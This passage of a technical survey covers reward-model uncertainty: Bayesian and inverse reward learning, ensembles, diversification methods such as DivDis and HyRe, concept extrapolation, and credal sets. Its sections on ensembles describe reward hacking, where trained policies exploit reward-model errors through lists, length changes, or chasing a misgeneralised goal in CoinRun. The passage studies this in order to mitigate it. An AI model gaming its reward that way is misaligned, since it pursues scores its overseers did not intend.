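The same is true of rules. All four rules in the harm example fit the labels on the ladder and the recipe. A designer who gives each rule a prior probability of 0.25 will assign a probability of 0.5 to the stunt being harmful. One who gives rule I a prior of 0.6, rule N 0.2 and the other two 0.1 each will assign 0.7. More labels on ladders and recipes would not change either probability, because all four rules fit them equally well.

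An even spread of probability depends on how the designer describes the unknown quantity, so it is less neutral than it looks. Suppose the rater makes no mistakes, so w certainly lies in the interval. The designer could spread the probability evenly over w, over w/(1 − w) (the number of caution points that one point of helpfulness is worth), or over the inverse of that ratio.

| Quantity with an even prior | Range | Probability that (6,4) beats (5,5) |
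|---|---|---|
| w | 0.375 to 0.545 | 4/15, or 0.27 |
| w/(1 − w) | 0.6 to 1.2 | 1/3, or 0.33 |
| (1 − w)/w | 0.83 to 1.67 | 1/5, or 0.20 |

The rater's answers are the same in every row, so the differences come entirely from the prior. If a system reports only "27%", readers can't see that the figure depends on the prior. Keeping several priors, as in a credal set, would reveal this dependence.

The choice of prior matters less once the feedback has narrowed w down. If further answers restrict w to between 0.49 and 0.52, the three priors give probabilities between 0.65 and 0.68. But rewards that differ only by potential shaping, or by an additive constant in a Bradley–Terry model, have the same likelihood, so feedback never changes their relative probabilities, which depend only on the prior.

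### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

A system can also apply Bayes' rule to a person's behaviour. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the usual likelihood for someone who takes action a in state s:

$$p(D\mid r)=\prod_{(s,a)\in D}\frac{e^{\beta Q^*_r(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\beta Q^*_r(s,a')}}$$

Here $Q^*_r(s,a)$, the *optimal Q-value*, is the expected discounted reward from taking action a and acting optimally afterwards. The number β measures how reliably the person picks better actions.

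When the injury risk is 10%, rewards A and B predict the same choices by the adviser who helps people with stunts, so observing those choices doesn't change the relative probability of A and B. At a 50% risk, the adviser refuses 82% of the time under A and 8% under B. If A and B start out equally likely, one refusal at this risk raises the probability of A to more than 90%.

Ramachandran and Amir introduced this approach in 2007. They used *Markov chain Monte Carlo*, a method that moves from one candidate reward to another and visits each about as often as its posterior probability warrants. Their method has to work out optimal behaviour again and again for new candidates, which takes too long for large problems. Bajgar and colleagues instead learn a distribution over Q-values and calculate the rewards from them:

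$$R(s,a)=Q^*(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a')\Big]$$

Computing rewards from Q-values takes one step, while computing Q-values from rewards requires solving the whole planning problem. The one-step calculation made it possible to learn from the raw pixels of two Atari games.

The distribution also records how the Q-values vary together. Adding the same amount to every Q-value in a state doesn't change the person's choice probabilities, so an observer can be very unsure of each value but still sure of the differences between them. Recording a separate range for each action would lose this information, just as a partial concept loses the link between the stunt and the post.

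A fast approximation of the posterior can understate the uncertainty. Bajgar and colleagues criticise a 2021 method by Chan and van der Schaar because it keeps a distribution over rewards but ties it to a single estimate of the Q-values, which makes the distribution much narrower than the true posterior. Bajgar and colleagues' own approximation learns only from its training states, so they recommend adding states that the expert never visited, where uncertainty matters most.

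A wrong model of the person can make even an exact posterior misleading. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, give the example of someone who teaches a robot to carry coffee. The teacher keeps the mug away from a laptop but pays little attention to how close it comes to a person. A standard likelihood treats the careless movements as evidence that this distance hardly matters. Merker and colleagues use statistical patterns in the demonstrations to detect neglected features, and then replace the posterior with a new prior in three parts:

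- For features that the teacher handled well, it keeps what the demonstrations revealed.
- For neglected features, it is flat, so that later comparisons decide their weights.
- For features that a language model judges irrelevant, it concentrates the weights near zero.

In simulations, this prior performed up to 30.8% better than the standard one when the robot could ask only a few questions. It depends on the language model sorting the features correctly. If the model wrongly classifies a feature as irrelevant, the new prior gives more weight to ignoring it.

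*The Alignment Auditor* (2025) also applies the idea to language models. It treats a model's outputs as behaviour and infers a distribution over the reward functions that could explain them. The paper reports that successive rounds of evidence reduce the ambiguity.

### Inverse reward design

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) argues that when a designer writes a reward function directly, the system should treat it as evidence about the intended reward. In the paper's example, an engineer programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. The engineer never thinks of lava, so the reward doesn't penalise it, and a robot that follows the reward literally drives straight through the lava.

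Their method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that work well in the environment they have in mind. Each reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the amount of grass crossed. Let φ̃ be the average features of the behaviour that the written reward w̃ produces in that training environment, M̃. If w is the intended reward, the probability of writing w̃ is

$$P(\tilde w\mid w,\tilde M)=\frac{\exp(\beta\,w\cdot\tilde\phi)}{Z(w)}$$

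where β measures how good the designer is at the task, and Z(w) adds up the same exponential over every reward that she could have written. Multiplying by the prior P(w) and rescaling gives the posterior.

Alice's training environment contains no lava, so the lava feature is zero whatever reward she writes. The weight on lava has no effect on the numerator or on Z(w), so the written reward gives no evidence about it. If the prior treats the weights as independent, the posterior for that weight is the same as its prior. A robot that plans cautiously avoids lava because some plausible weights make it disastrous.

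Another experiment used a robot with two sensors that always agreed in training. The written reward used only one of them. In the new environment, some cells looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other. The robot that took the written reward literally went to these cells, but the robot using inverse reward design went to a target that both sensors recognised. The tank story has the same ambiguity.

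Calculating Z(w) exactly would require solving a planning problem for every reward that Alice might have written, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also use an approximation that takes less computation. The robot works out how it would behave under the written reward in training, treats that behaviour as if a person had demonstrated it β times, and applies inverse reinforcement learning.

The method can discard useful evidence. Suppose a designer thinks only of the ladder and the recipe and writes "a request is harmful if it involves injury". All four rules give the same verdicts on those two cases, so under the method's assumption her sentence is no better evidence for I than for N. But someone who mentions injury and not consent probably cares about injury. A likelihood for written rules should depend on the words as well as the behaviour they produce.

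Having the designer write a separate reward for each environment can help, as in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018). The method treats these rewards as independent evidence about one true reward and multiplies their likelihoods. For example, a designer who had to write a rule just for stunts would have to decide whether consent matters there. A prior is still necessary, and *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explicitly requires one.

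### Ensembles as approximate posteriors

Modern reward models have far too many weights to compute an exact posterior over them, so developers often train an *ensemble*, a group of models for the same task. If the members were independent draws from the posterior, the share that classify the stunt as harmful would estimate the probability that it is harmful.

Developers can make the members differ by changing the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples, by training each member on different data, or by starting from separately pretrained models. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes designs that need less compute, such as one shared network with several output layers, or several LoRA adapters on the same model. Another design averages the members' weights into a single model, which may make the scores more reliable but leaves no disagreement to inspect.

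A small sample can miss open cases even if it is drawn exactly from the posterior. If all four rules are equally likely, five independent draws all agree about the stunt one time in 16. If the rules that classify the stunt as harmful have only 10% of the posterior probability, five draws include none of them 59% of the time.

Ordinary training also doesn't draw from the posterior. Every run has the same inductive bias, which may lead nearly all of them to the same rule. If each run learns N with probability 0.95, all five members of the ensemble learn N 77% of the time. Five draws from an even posterior over the four rules would all be N only about 0.1% of the time. When all five members learn N, they all predict that the stunt is harmless, even though I and I-or-N fit the labels equally well.

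### Reward hacking and shared errors

Much of the early work on reward-model ensembles tried to prevent *reward hacking*, in which a language model gets high scores by exploiting a reward model's mistakes. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023), a reward model with 7 billion parameters took the place of human raters. The researchers trained five smaller models on its judgements, changing only the seed, and combined their scores in three ways:

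$$R_{\text{mean}}=\frac1k\sum_i R_i,\qquad R_{\text{worst}}=\min_i R_i,\qquad R_{\text{var}}=R_{\text{mean}}-\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(R_i)$$

The worst-case rule uses the lowest score, and the variance-penalised rule subtracts more when the members disagree.

In one test, a language model wrote up to 12,500 replies to a prompt and the ensemble picked the best. The ensembles improved the final result, as scored by the large reward model, by up to about 30% over a single model, or about 75% when a quarter of the labels were wrong. The worst-case and variance-penalised rules showed no reward hacking in this test, but the mean did when labels were wrong. When Coste and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead, the two cautious rules needed a small KL penalty to prevent reward hacking completely.

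Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less optimistic conclusion. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the seed, and fine-tuned each one five times, giving 25 reward models per task and size. The 25 models in each group had nearly the same accuracy on data similar to their training data. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 replies, they chose different ones more than half the time, for both summaries and helpful answers.

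Ensembles of reward models with different pretraining seeds worked better than ensembles that differed only in fine-tuning. On a summarisation task, summaries picked by a single reward model of the largest size beat those of the original language model 85.3% of the time. This rose to 87.3% for ensembles with different fine-tuning and 90% for ensembles with different pretraining.

But some reward hacking remained. After reinforcement learning for helpfulness, about half of the answers contained lists, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected replies in the human comparisons. Training for quality doubled the length of summaries, while training for factual accuracy made them shorter and less specific. The ensembles did not prevent these changes because all their members rewarded them. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles represent uncertainty well near the boundary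 between good and bad replies, but underestimate it far from the training data, where every member may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

These results limit the earlier paper's findings more than they contradict them. Coste and colleagues measured success with the same model that produced the labels, while Eisenstein and colleagues trained on human comparisons and looked for specific kinds of reward hacking. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) likewise concludes that ensembles can't eliminate the problem without more information about unfamiliar replies. Training models to disagree is a more direct way to look for the generalisations these ensembles miss.

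### Ten reward models trained on the same data

*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) measured how much reward models vary when the data and settings are the same. The researchers trained a version of the Gemma-2B language model on about 50,000 comparisons. They then froze the network, gave it ten separate output layers and trained all ten on the same comparisons.

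They tested the ten layers on four parts of RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models: chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. For each preferred reply, they calculated the variance of the ten scores. The variances ranged from about 3 to 14, with a mean above 4 in every part. A variance of 4 is a standard deviation of 2 points. In the Bradley–Terry formula, increasing the gap between two replies' scores from 0 to 2 points raises the probability that the higher-scoring reply is preferred from 0.50 to 0.88.

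The ten layers could have produced this spread even if they all ranked every reply the same way, because each could add a different constant to its scores. The researchers therefore also calculated the variance of the difference between the preferred and rejected replies' scores, in which these constants cancel out. This variance was still substantial, so the layers differ by more than constants.

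This check doesn't rule out differences in scale. If one layer's scores are exactly double another's, the gaps between the replies' scores differ, but both layers always prefer the same reply. The variance therefore doesn't measure how often the layers disagree about which reply is better.

Because the models shared a network and only their output layers could differ, the experiment also can't reveal disagreements that would come from learning different features. Some of the variance may come from stopping early, since the layers trained for only half a pass through the data. On fixed features, the Bradley–Terry loss has no separate local minima, so longer training should make the layers more alike, except on combinations of features that the comparisons never vary.

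Banerjee and colleagues used the variance to train the small language model GPT-2. Their method discourages the model from moving away from its original behaviour, more strongly where the ten scores disagree. They trained 80 models with this method and 80 without it, and scored them all with a larger reward model that stood in for the true reward. Of the models trained without the method, 29% ended up worse than the original, compared with 5% of those trained with it. The average reward did not differ significantly between the two groups. Their proof that the method reduces this risk assumes that errors are random noise around the true reward. The shared errors that Eisenstein and colleagues found violate that assumption.

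### One formula for combining the scores

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the three rules for combining scores are related. Suppose K members give a reply the scores r₁ to r_K. The mean gives each member a weight of 1/K. Now imagine an adversary who chooses new weights q to make the combined score as low as possible, but pays a penalty for departing from equal weights:

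$$\tilde r=\min_q\Big[\sum_i q_i r_i+\beta\sum_i q_i\log(Kq_i)\Big]$$

The penalty is β times the KL divergence between the new weights and equal ones. The solution takes three steps:

1. Setting the derivatives to zero, with the weights adding up to 1, gives $q_i=e^{-r_i/\beta}/\sum_j e^{-r_j/\beta}$. Members with low scores get more weight.
2. Let C be the average of $e^{-r_i/\beta}$ over the members. Then $\log(Kq_i)=-r_i/\beta-\log C$.
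3. Substituting this into the penalty produces a term $-\sum_i q_i r_i$, which cancels the first sum and leaves −β log C.

The effective reward is therefore

$$\tilde r=-\beta\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]=\mu-\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}+\frac{\kappa_3}{6\beta^2}-\cdots$$

where μ is the mean score, σ² is the variance and κ₃ measures how lopsided the scores are. When β is very large, any change of weights is too expensive and only the mean remains. When β approaches zero, changing the weights is free, so all the weight goes to the lowest score. Stopping the series after the variance gives the variance-penalised rule with λ = 1/(2β), which is exact if the scores follow a bell curve.

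Suppose eight of ten members give a reply 3 points and two give it −2. The mean is 2 and the variance is 4.

| β | Effective reward | Variance-penalised rule |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 1.78 | 1.80 |
| 1 | −0.42 | 0.00 |
| 0.25 | −1.60 | −6.00 |
| Approaching 0 | −2.00 | no lower limit |

At β = 1, the two critical members have 97% of the weight. Below β = 0.5, the variance-penalised rule gives a lower score than any member, which no weighted average of the members could produce. Hahami and colleagues still recommend this rule as a default for small ensembles, because estimates of the later terms are unreliable. With five members, even the estimated variance has a typical error of about 71%.

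The formula doesn't determine how cautious a system should be. Hahami and colleagues set β equal to the strength of the KL penalty that keeps a language model close to its original behaviour. They do this for simplicity and note that the two numbers can differ. They also derive an optimistic version, β log E[exp(r/β)], by treating high reward as a sign of success and averaging over the uncertainty. At β = 1, the optimistic version gives the ten scores a value of 2.78, while the cautious version gives −0.42. Both calculations use the same ensemble, so the choice between caution and optimism must be based on something other than the ensemble.

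All these rules except the mean also need scores with comparable zero points. Suppose one member scores helping at 1 and refusing at 0, while another scores helping at 4 and refusing at 6. The lowest scores are 1 for helping and 0 for refusing, so the worst-case rule favours helping. Subtracting 5 from both of the second member's scores changes none of its predicted comparisons, but the lowest scores become −1 for helping and 0 for refusing, so the rule now favours refusing. Eisenstein and colleagues solved this by adding a small training penalty that pushes the two scores in each comparison to sum to zero.

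### What averaging discards

The mean avoids the problem with constants but hides disagreement. In the first reward-model example, averaging the model that penalises only injury with the one that penalises only lack of consent produces exactly the third model, which penalises both at half the strength. A reader who sees only the average can't tell that it came from two opposed views of harm.

Averaging probabilities has the same effect. Entropy can distinguish two ensembles with the same average probability, because the entropy of that average equals the members' average entropy plus an amount that comes from disagreement between them.

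| Members' probabilities that the stunt is harmful | Average | Members' average entropy | Due to disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten members at 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Five at 0.95 and five at 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.29 bits | 0.71 bits |

One reliable label on the stunt would count heavily against half of the members of the second ensemble but would not favour any member of the first. The first ensemble's members may all give 0.5 because they have learned that raters split evenly, or because none of them has learned anything about stunts.

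Agreement within an ensemble therefore doesn't imply agreement among people. If raters call three-quarters of stunts harmful, as in the dataset of 100 labels, then with enough labels every member would predict 0.75. The disagreement term would fall to zero, although the raters would be as divided as before.

Like partial concepts, averages for each case lose the links between cases. If half of the ensemble's members have learned I and half N, the stunt and the post each have a 0.5 probability of being harmful, and exactly one of them is. If half have learned I-and-N and half I-or-N, the averages are the same, but either both are harmful or neither is. Under the first ensemble, a chatbot that helps with both requests is certain to assist with one harm, while under the second it has an even chance of assisting with two or none.

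## Training models to disagree where the labels are silent

Five reward models trained in the usual way may all learn N, because nothing in their training favours a second rule. Training can encourage them to learn different rules by rewarding disagreement on unlabelled cases while they still fit the labels. This requires knowing only whether the models' verdicts differ, not which verdict is right. Unlabelled cases are usually easy to obtain, since a company that runs a chatbot already has a large store of requests that nobody has judged.

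A single model's uncertainty is a poor substitute for disagreement between models. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) explains that a model that has learned a misleading feature also bases its uncertainty on that feature. It can then be confidently wrong about the cases that would expose the mistake.

### How DivDis works

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) introduced a method called DivDis. Its running example is a classifier trained on pictures of cows on grass and camels on sand, which could be sorting them by animal or by background. DivDis also needs unlabelled pictures from the setting where people will use the classifier, which may include cows in the desert.

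The method trains one network with several output layers, called *heads*, each of which represents a rule. Training minimises

$$\sum_i L(f_i)+\lambda_1\sum_{i\neq j} I(f_i;f_j)+\lambda_2\sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\hat y_i)\,\|\,p(y)\big)$$

The first term is each head's ordinary loss on the labelled data. The second penalises *mutual information*, which measures how much one head's verdicts on the unlabelled cases help to predict another's:

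$$I(f_i;f_j)=\sum_{a,b}p(a,b)\log_2\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

Here p(a,b) is the probability that head i gives verdict a and head j gives verdict b, averaged over the unlabelled cases. The result is zero if the heads' verdicts are statistically independent. Rewarding opposite verdicts would be simpler, but a head can produce them by using the same feature as the other head in reverse.

A head that classifies every unlabelled case as harmful also has zero mutual information with every other head. The third term discourages this by penalising a head if its overall mix of predictions departs from an expected mix p(y), which designers can copy from the labelled data.

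To choose a head, DivDis has a person label the few unlabelled cases on which the heads' predictions differ most, then keeps the head that gets the most right. A single labelled example, such as a cow in the desert, may be enough. A person can sometimes choose without any new labels by looking at what each head responds to. On pictures that combined a handwritten digit with a vehicle, heat maps showed that one head relied on the digit and the other on the vehicle.

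### The objective on the harm example

Suppose DivDis trains two heads on the labels for the ladder and the recipe, and the unlabelled data contain all four kinds of case equally often. Whatever verdict I gives, N says "harmful" half the time, so these two heads share 0 bits. I-and-N and I-or-N are both "harmful" on a quarter of the cases and both "harmless" on another quarter. On the remaining half, I-or-N says "harmful" and I-and-N says "harmless". They share

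$$\tfrac14\log_2\frac{1/4}{\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac34}+\tfrac12\log_2\frac{1/2}{\tfrac34\cdot\tfrac34}+\tfrac14\log_2\frac{1/4}{\tfrac34\cdot\tfrac14}\approx 0.12\text{ bits}$$

The table also shows what happens if the unlabelled data contain only stunts and posts, in equal numbers.

| Rules learned by the two heads | Bits shared, all four kinds | Bits shared, stunts and posts only |
|---|---|---|
| I and N | 0 | 1 |
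| I-and-N and I-or-N | 0.12 | 0 |
| One from each of the pairs above | 0.31 | 0 |
| I and I again | 1 | 1 |

With all four kinds, DivDis prefers I and N, although I-and-N and I-or-N disagree on just as many cases. One label on the stunt then decides between I and N. Choosing with randomly selected labels takes more work. Lee and colleagues prove that

$$m=\frac{2(\ln 2N-\ln\delta)}{\Delta^2}$$

random labels are enough to find the best of N heads with probability 1 − δ, where Δ is the gap between the error rates of the best head and the runner-up. If I is correct, N is wrong on half of the cases, and the formula gives 36 labels for 95% confidence. With 20 heads and the same gap it gives 54, so extra heads add little to the cost of choosing.

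The second dataset defeats the objective because it contains only disputed cases. I and N always give opposite verdicts on these cases, so each predicts the other perfectly and the mutual-information penalty is as high as for two copies of I. I-and-N and I-or-N avoid this penalty because each gives the same verdict on every stunt and post. The regulariser penalises those constant heads, but it can't distinguish I and N from two copies of I. A head can avoid both penalties by giving every stunt and post a probability of one half, but this leaves the disputed cases undecided and reveals no second rule.

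### Results from 2022

The main test used pictures of birds, and in the training data every waterbird appeared over water and every landbird over land. Lee and colleagues measured each classifier's accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of bird and background it handled worst. An ordinary ensemble of two models scored 34.8%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Using extra labels to pick the better of the two raised this only to 36.0%, presumably because both had learned the background. DivDis with two heads reached 82.4%. Unlike the ensemble, DivDis also trained on unlabelled pictures in which birds and backgrounds didn't always match, so this comparison doesn't separate the benefit of its objective from that of the extra data.

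DivDis also worked on text. In one task, a classifier had to judge how two sentences were related, and contradiction was perfectly correlated with words such as "never" in the training data. Accuracy on the worst group was 71.5% for DivDis and 22.8% for ordinary training. On the bird pictures and a set of celebrity photographs, DivDis did better with four labels than two rival methods did with 128.

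Other results were weaker. When the celebrity data included some exceptions to the misleading pattern, DivDis scored 55.0% on the worst group, while a method that gives more weight to hard examples scored 81.1% when tuned using group labels. In a medical test, many X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung showed the chest drain used to treat it, so a classifier could learn to detect drains instead of the condition. For patients without a drain, DivDis raised the chance that a diseased scan would score above a healthy one from 0.717 to 0.737. To get this result, the researchers balanced the unlabelled scans between those with and without drains, which they could do only because they already knew that drains were the problem.

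### Changing the unlabelled data and the network

Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, re-ran DivDis and a similar method, D-BAT, using the original code. D-BAT trains its models one after another and rewards each new model for disagreeing with the earlier ones on unlabelled cases.

On the pictures of digits and vehicles, they varied how often the digit matched the correct label in the unlabelled data. DivDis worked best when it matched half the time, and D-BAT when it never matched. Accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points away from these values. In the harm example, I and N agree on half of the cases in the first unlabelled dataset, which suits DivDis, and on none in the second, which suits D-BAT. But a designer who doesn't yet know what the misleading feature is can't easily measure how often it matches the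 right answer.

Results also depend on the network's architecture and pretraining. On two image datasets, switching from the best combination to the second best lowered scores by 10 to 20 points, and no combination was best on both. The best network changed with the unlabelled data. With one unlabelled set, D-BAT scored 89.2% using a simple network and 56.7% using a ResNet, a standard image network. With another, the simple network scored 55.4% and the ResNet 77.0%. So even with a penalty for agreement, inductive bias still affects the rules that the heads find.

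Adding heads didn't compensate for a poor network. With the second-best network on the bird pictures, DivDis scored 49.4% with two heads and 48.4% with five. Benoit and colleagues assumed that someone always picks the best head, so the low scores mean that none of the heads had learned a good rule.

### A hundred heads on a reward model

Yoonho Lee, the lead author of the DivDis paper, later helped develop a method for reward models that drops the penalty for agreement. Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, describe this method, HyRe, which puts 100 heads on one reward model. To keep the heads from becoming identical, it adds the output of a fixed, randomly initialised network to each. It then uses a few labelled comparisons from a particular user or task to weight the heads:

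$$w_k=\frac{e^{-\text{errors}_k}}{\sum_j e^{-\text{errors}_j}}$$

If four heads had learned the four harm rules, a "harmful" label on the stunt would give the heads for I and I-or-N weights of 0.37 each, and those for N and I-and-N 0.13 each. One mistaken label would therefore lower the correct rule's weight without eliminating the rule, whereas it would remove the rule from a version space.

The researchers tested HyRe on RewardBench with two sizes of reward model. "Best possible weights" are weights chosen using the test answers.

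| Reward model | Original | Equal weights | 1 label per dataset | 5 labels | 10 labels | Best possible weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 88.4% | 87.1% | 86.5% | 88.5% | 89.7% | 93.1% |
| 8 billion parameters | 94.0% | 94.0% | 94.3% | 94.7% | 95.0% | 97.2% |

The last column shows that the heads differed in useful ways that equal weighting hid. But the gains from a few labels were small, and a single label made the smaller model slightly worse.

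When the researchers adapted the heads to comparisons about harmlessness, accuracy rose from 50.9% to 57.7%. A model fine-tuned on the harmlessness data reached 73.3%, although its accuracy on helpfulness fell to 32.1%. The adapted heads probably did worse on harmlessness because no weighting of the 100 heads came close to the raters' idea of it. HyRe also brought no improvement on four other datasets, and its developers suspect that the behaviour these required lay outside the range of the heads.

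### Model splintering and concept extrapolation

Stuart Armstrong, who showed with Mindermann that behaviour alone doesn't reveal preferences, has built a broader research programme around the same idea of finding several rules and then choosing between them. Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023) define its terms in *Concept Extrapolation*. Most human concepts refer to features that usually occur together. *Model splintering* happens when those features stop occurring together and the old definition no longer works well. For example, people once defined death as the heart stopping, because permanent unresponsiveness and the decay of the brain followed. Surgeons can now stop a heart and restart it, so a police robot using the old definition would arrest them for killing their patients.

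*Concept extrapolation* means extending a concept to a new situation while preserving as much of its meaning as possible. Its proponents call this *value extrapolation* when the concept is a goal or a reward. In the harm example, injury and lack of consent coincide in both labelled cases. The stunt involves one without the other, so a system asked about it should produce several candidate rules instead of continuing with the one it has.

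Which candidates are worth producing depends on the unlabelled data. In the AXRP interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong describes pictures of two handwritten digits, one above the other. Two zeros are labelled "zero" and two ones are labelled "one". People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but the upper left curve of the top zero would also fit the labels, as would hundreds of other details. If the system is then given unlabelled pictures of a zero above a one, the top and bottom digits become the useful candidates, whereas other candidates become useful if it is given digits whose left and right halves don't match. DivDis depends on unlabelled data in the same way.

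Armstrong thinks that finding the right candidate is harder than choosing it from a list. Suppose a system gets rewards for videos of happy people. The intended goal might be to produce such videos or to make actual people happy. He argues that if the system treats both as possible goals, most of the problem is already solved. He sees asking a person to choose as a temporary measure for current systems, and wants later ones to extrapolate human feedback too or to act cautiously given all the candidates.

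### ACE on CoinRun

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, applied this approach to the video game in which agents learned to run to the end of a level and ignore the coin. Their method, ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), worked as follows:

1. An agent trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end.
2. It explored 50 levels with the coin in random places and recorded the first 50 time-steps of each, without receiving any rewards.
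3. ACE compared these recordings with rewarded and unrewarded moments from training, and produced two reward functions. One corresponded to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin.
4. A person could look at a high-scoring image for each function and pick the one that matched the intended goal.
5. The agent trained for another 100,000 time-steps on the chosen reward.

The researchers then tested the agents on 50,000 new levels.

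| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random mix of rightward moves | 55.50% |
| Standard trained agent | 59.13% |
| ACE, maximising the average of both rewards | 65.42% |
| ACE, after a person picked the reward | 71.70% |

An agent that only runs to the right gets more than half of the coins because they are on its way, so the totals are weak evidence of what each agent was pursuing. The agents' behaviour on one level is clearer evidence, because the standard agent passed the coin and kept jumping against the right-hand wall, while the ACE agent went back for the coin.

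The comparison has several weaknesses. Only the ACE agent had extra practice on levels with misplaced coins, which could account for some of the difference. The experiment covered one game, and the researchers knew both possible goals before they started. ACE is a proprietary algorithm from Aligned AI, where Armstrong works, so its vendor ran the test. The paper doesn't explain how ACE derives its reward functions, so other researchers can't reproduce the result from the paper. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that ACE could scale to a full solution of goal misgeneralisation, which goes far beyond this evidence.

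### Is the intended rule among the candidates?

If the search misses the intended rule, a person can only choose the least bad of the rules it found. Suppose the intended rule is I-or-N, but DivDis has found I and N. If a rater labels the stunt harmful, DivDis keeps I and will treat the mocking post as harmless. If the rater also labels the post harmful, each head gets one of the two cases wrong, so neither rule is right. DivDis still returns a head, so a designer has to check how well the chosen head matches the rater's labels.

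DivDis also can't detect a mistake that all its heads share, because it requests labels only for cases where they disagree. Labelling randomly chosen cases might reveal such a mistake, but picking the better head this way takes more labels. On the pictures of digits and vehicles, one label on a disputed case was enough, while random selection took up to 32.

A larger and more varied list doesn't guarantee coverage either. Benoit and colleagues prove that, for n open cases, there can be 2n − 1 rules of which any two agree on at most half of the cases, but none is right about more than half. In the harm example, n = 2. If I-or-N is the intended rule, any two of the other three rules agree on at most one case, and each is wrong about the stunt, the post or both. Neural networks can represent almost any pattern of verdicts, so a search guided only by diversity might need a number of heads that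 grows exponentially with n. In a simple two-dimensional problem, 20 DivDis heads did cover the range of fitting rules, but every head had to be a straight line.

The intended rule may also be too complex for training to find. Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on collages of four small pictures, any of which could explain the labels. With four heads, the best head for the handwritten digits was 99.4% accurate. The best head for the photographs of real objects was 53.4% accurate, barely above chance, while the ideal comparison model reached 68.7%. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that data can contain enough information to remove a misleading correlation even when doing so is computationally intractable. If that correlation doesn't vary between the settings in the data, even unlimited data may not be enough.

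The search may also find differences that nobody cares about. The request about the ladder might be longer than the one about the recipe, and then "long requests are harmful" fits both labels. If length is unrelated to injury in the unlabelled data, a head for length and a head for injury can share 0 bits of information, as I and N do. With only two heads, one then learns length instead of consent.

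Daniel Filan, who interviewed Armstrong, pressed a version of this objection. The Bitcoin blockchain, a public record of transactions, reaches a new length almost every day. A rule that reverses all of someone's preferences at the next length fits everything observed so far. Armstrong replied that such rules tend to cancel out, since for each one that reverses a preference, another doubles it. He also appealed to simplicity and argued that people would reject sudden reversals if asked about their own preferences. These replies are reasonable, but they amount to a prior over rules. A prior that filters out request length could also filter out consent if its designer had never thought that consent mattered.

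No general test shows whether a list of candidate rules includes the intended one. In the experiments with birds, chest drains and coins, researchers knew the alternative rule in advance and could check whether the method found it. When they don't know it, agreement among the heads on a new case may mean that the verdict is reliable, or that the search missed a rule that would have given a different verdict.

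## Credal sets, which give ranges of probability

A posterior's exact numbers come from the prior in cases that the feedback leaves open. In the weight example, three neutral-looking priors gave probabilities of 0.20, 0.27 and 0.33 for the same comparison. A system with no good reason to choose one prior can keep all three and report a range from 0.20 to 0.33. A set of probability distributions used in this way is called a *credal set*.

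The philosopher Isaac Levi named credal sets, and Peter Walley later built a general theory around them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares a credal set to a committee. Each distribution in the set represents one member's opinions, and the whole committee represents one person's beliefs.

### Lower and upper expectation

The *lower probability* of a statement A is the smallest probability that any distribution in the set 𝒫 gives it, and the *upper probability* is the largest. As Chau, Caprio and Muandet (2025), in *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics*, point out, each determines the other:

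$$\underline P(A)=\min_{p\in\mathcal P}p(A),\qquad \overline P(A)=\max_{p\in\mathcal P}p(A)=1-\underline P(\text{not }A)$$

In the harm example, a distribution gives the four rules weights that add up to 1. Only I and I-or-N classify the stunt as harmful, so the probability that it is harmful is the sum of their weights. With no constraint on the weights, that probability can be anything from 0 to 1. If the designers consider none of the rules far-fetched, they might require each to have a weight of at least 0.1. Then I and I-or-N together have at least 0.2, and so do N and I-and-N, so the probability of harm ranges from 0.2 to 0.8.

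| Statement | Range with no constraint | Range if every weight is at least 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| The stunt is harmful | 0 to 1 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| The stunt or the post is harmful | 0 to 1 | 0.3 to 0.9 |
| Both are harmful | 0 to 1 | 0.1 to 0.7 |
| The stunt is harmful or it is not | 1 | 1 |

The *lower expectation* and *upper expectation* of a quantity are the smallest and largest averages that the set allows. If helping with the stunt is worth 2 when the stunt is harmless and −3 when it is harmful, its expected value is 2 − 5p, where p is the probability of harm. With the constraint, the lower expectation is −2 and the upper is 1. Expected values change linearly with the weights, so the extremes always occur at the corners of the set. This set has four corners, each with a weight of 0.7 on one rule and 0.1 on each of the others. A system that stores these corners can calculate every range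 in the table.

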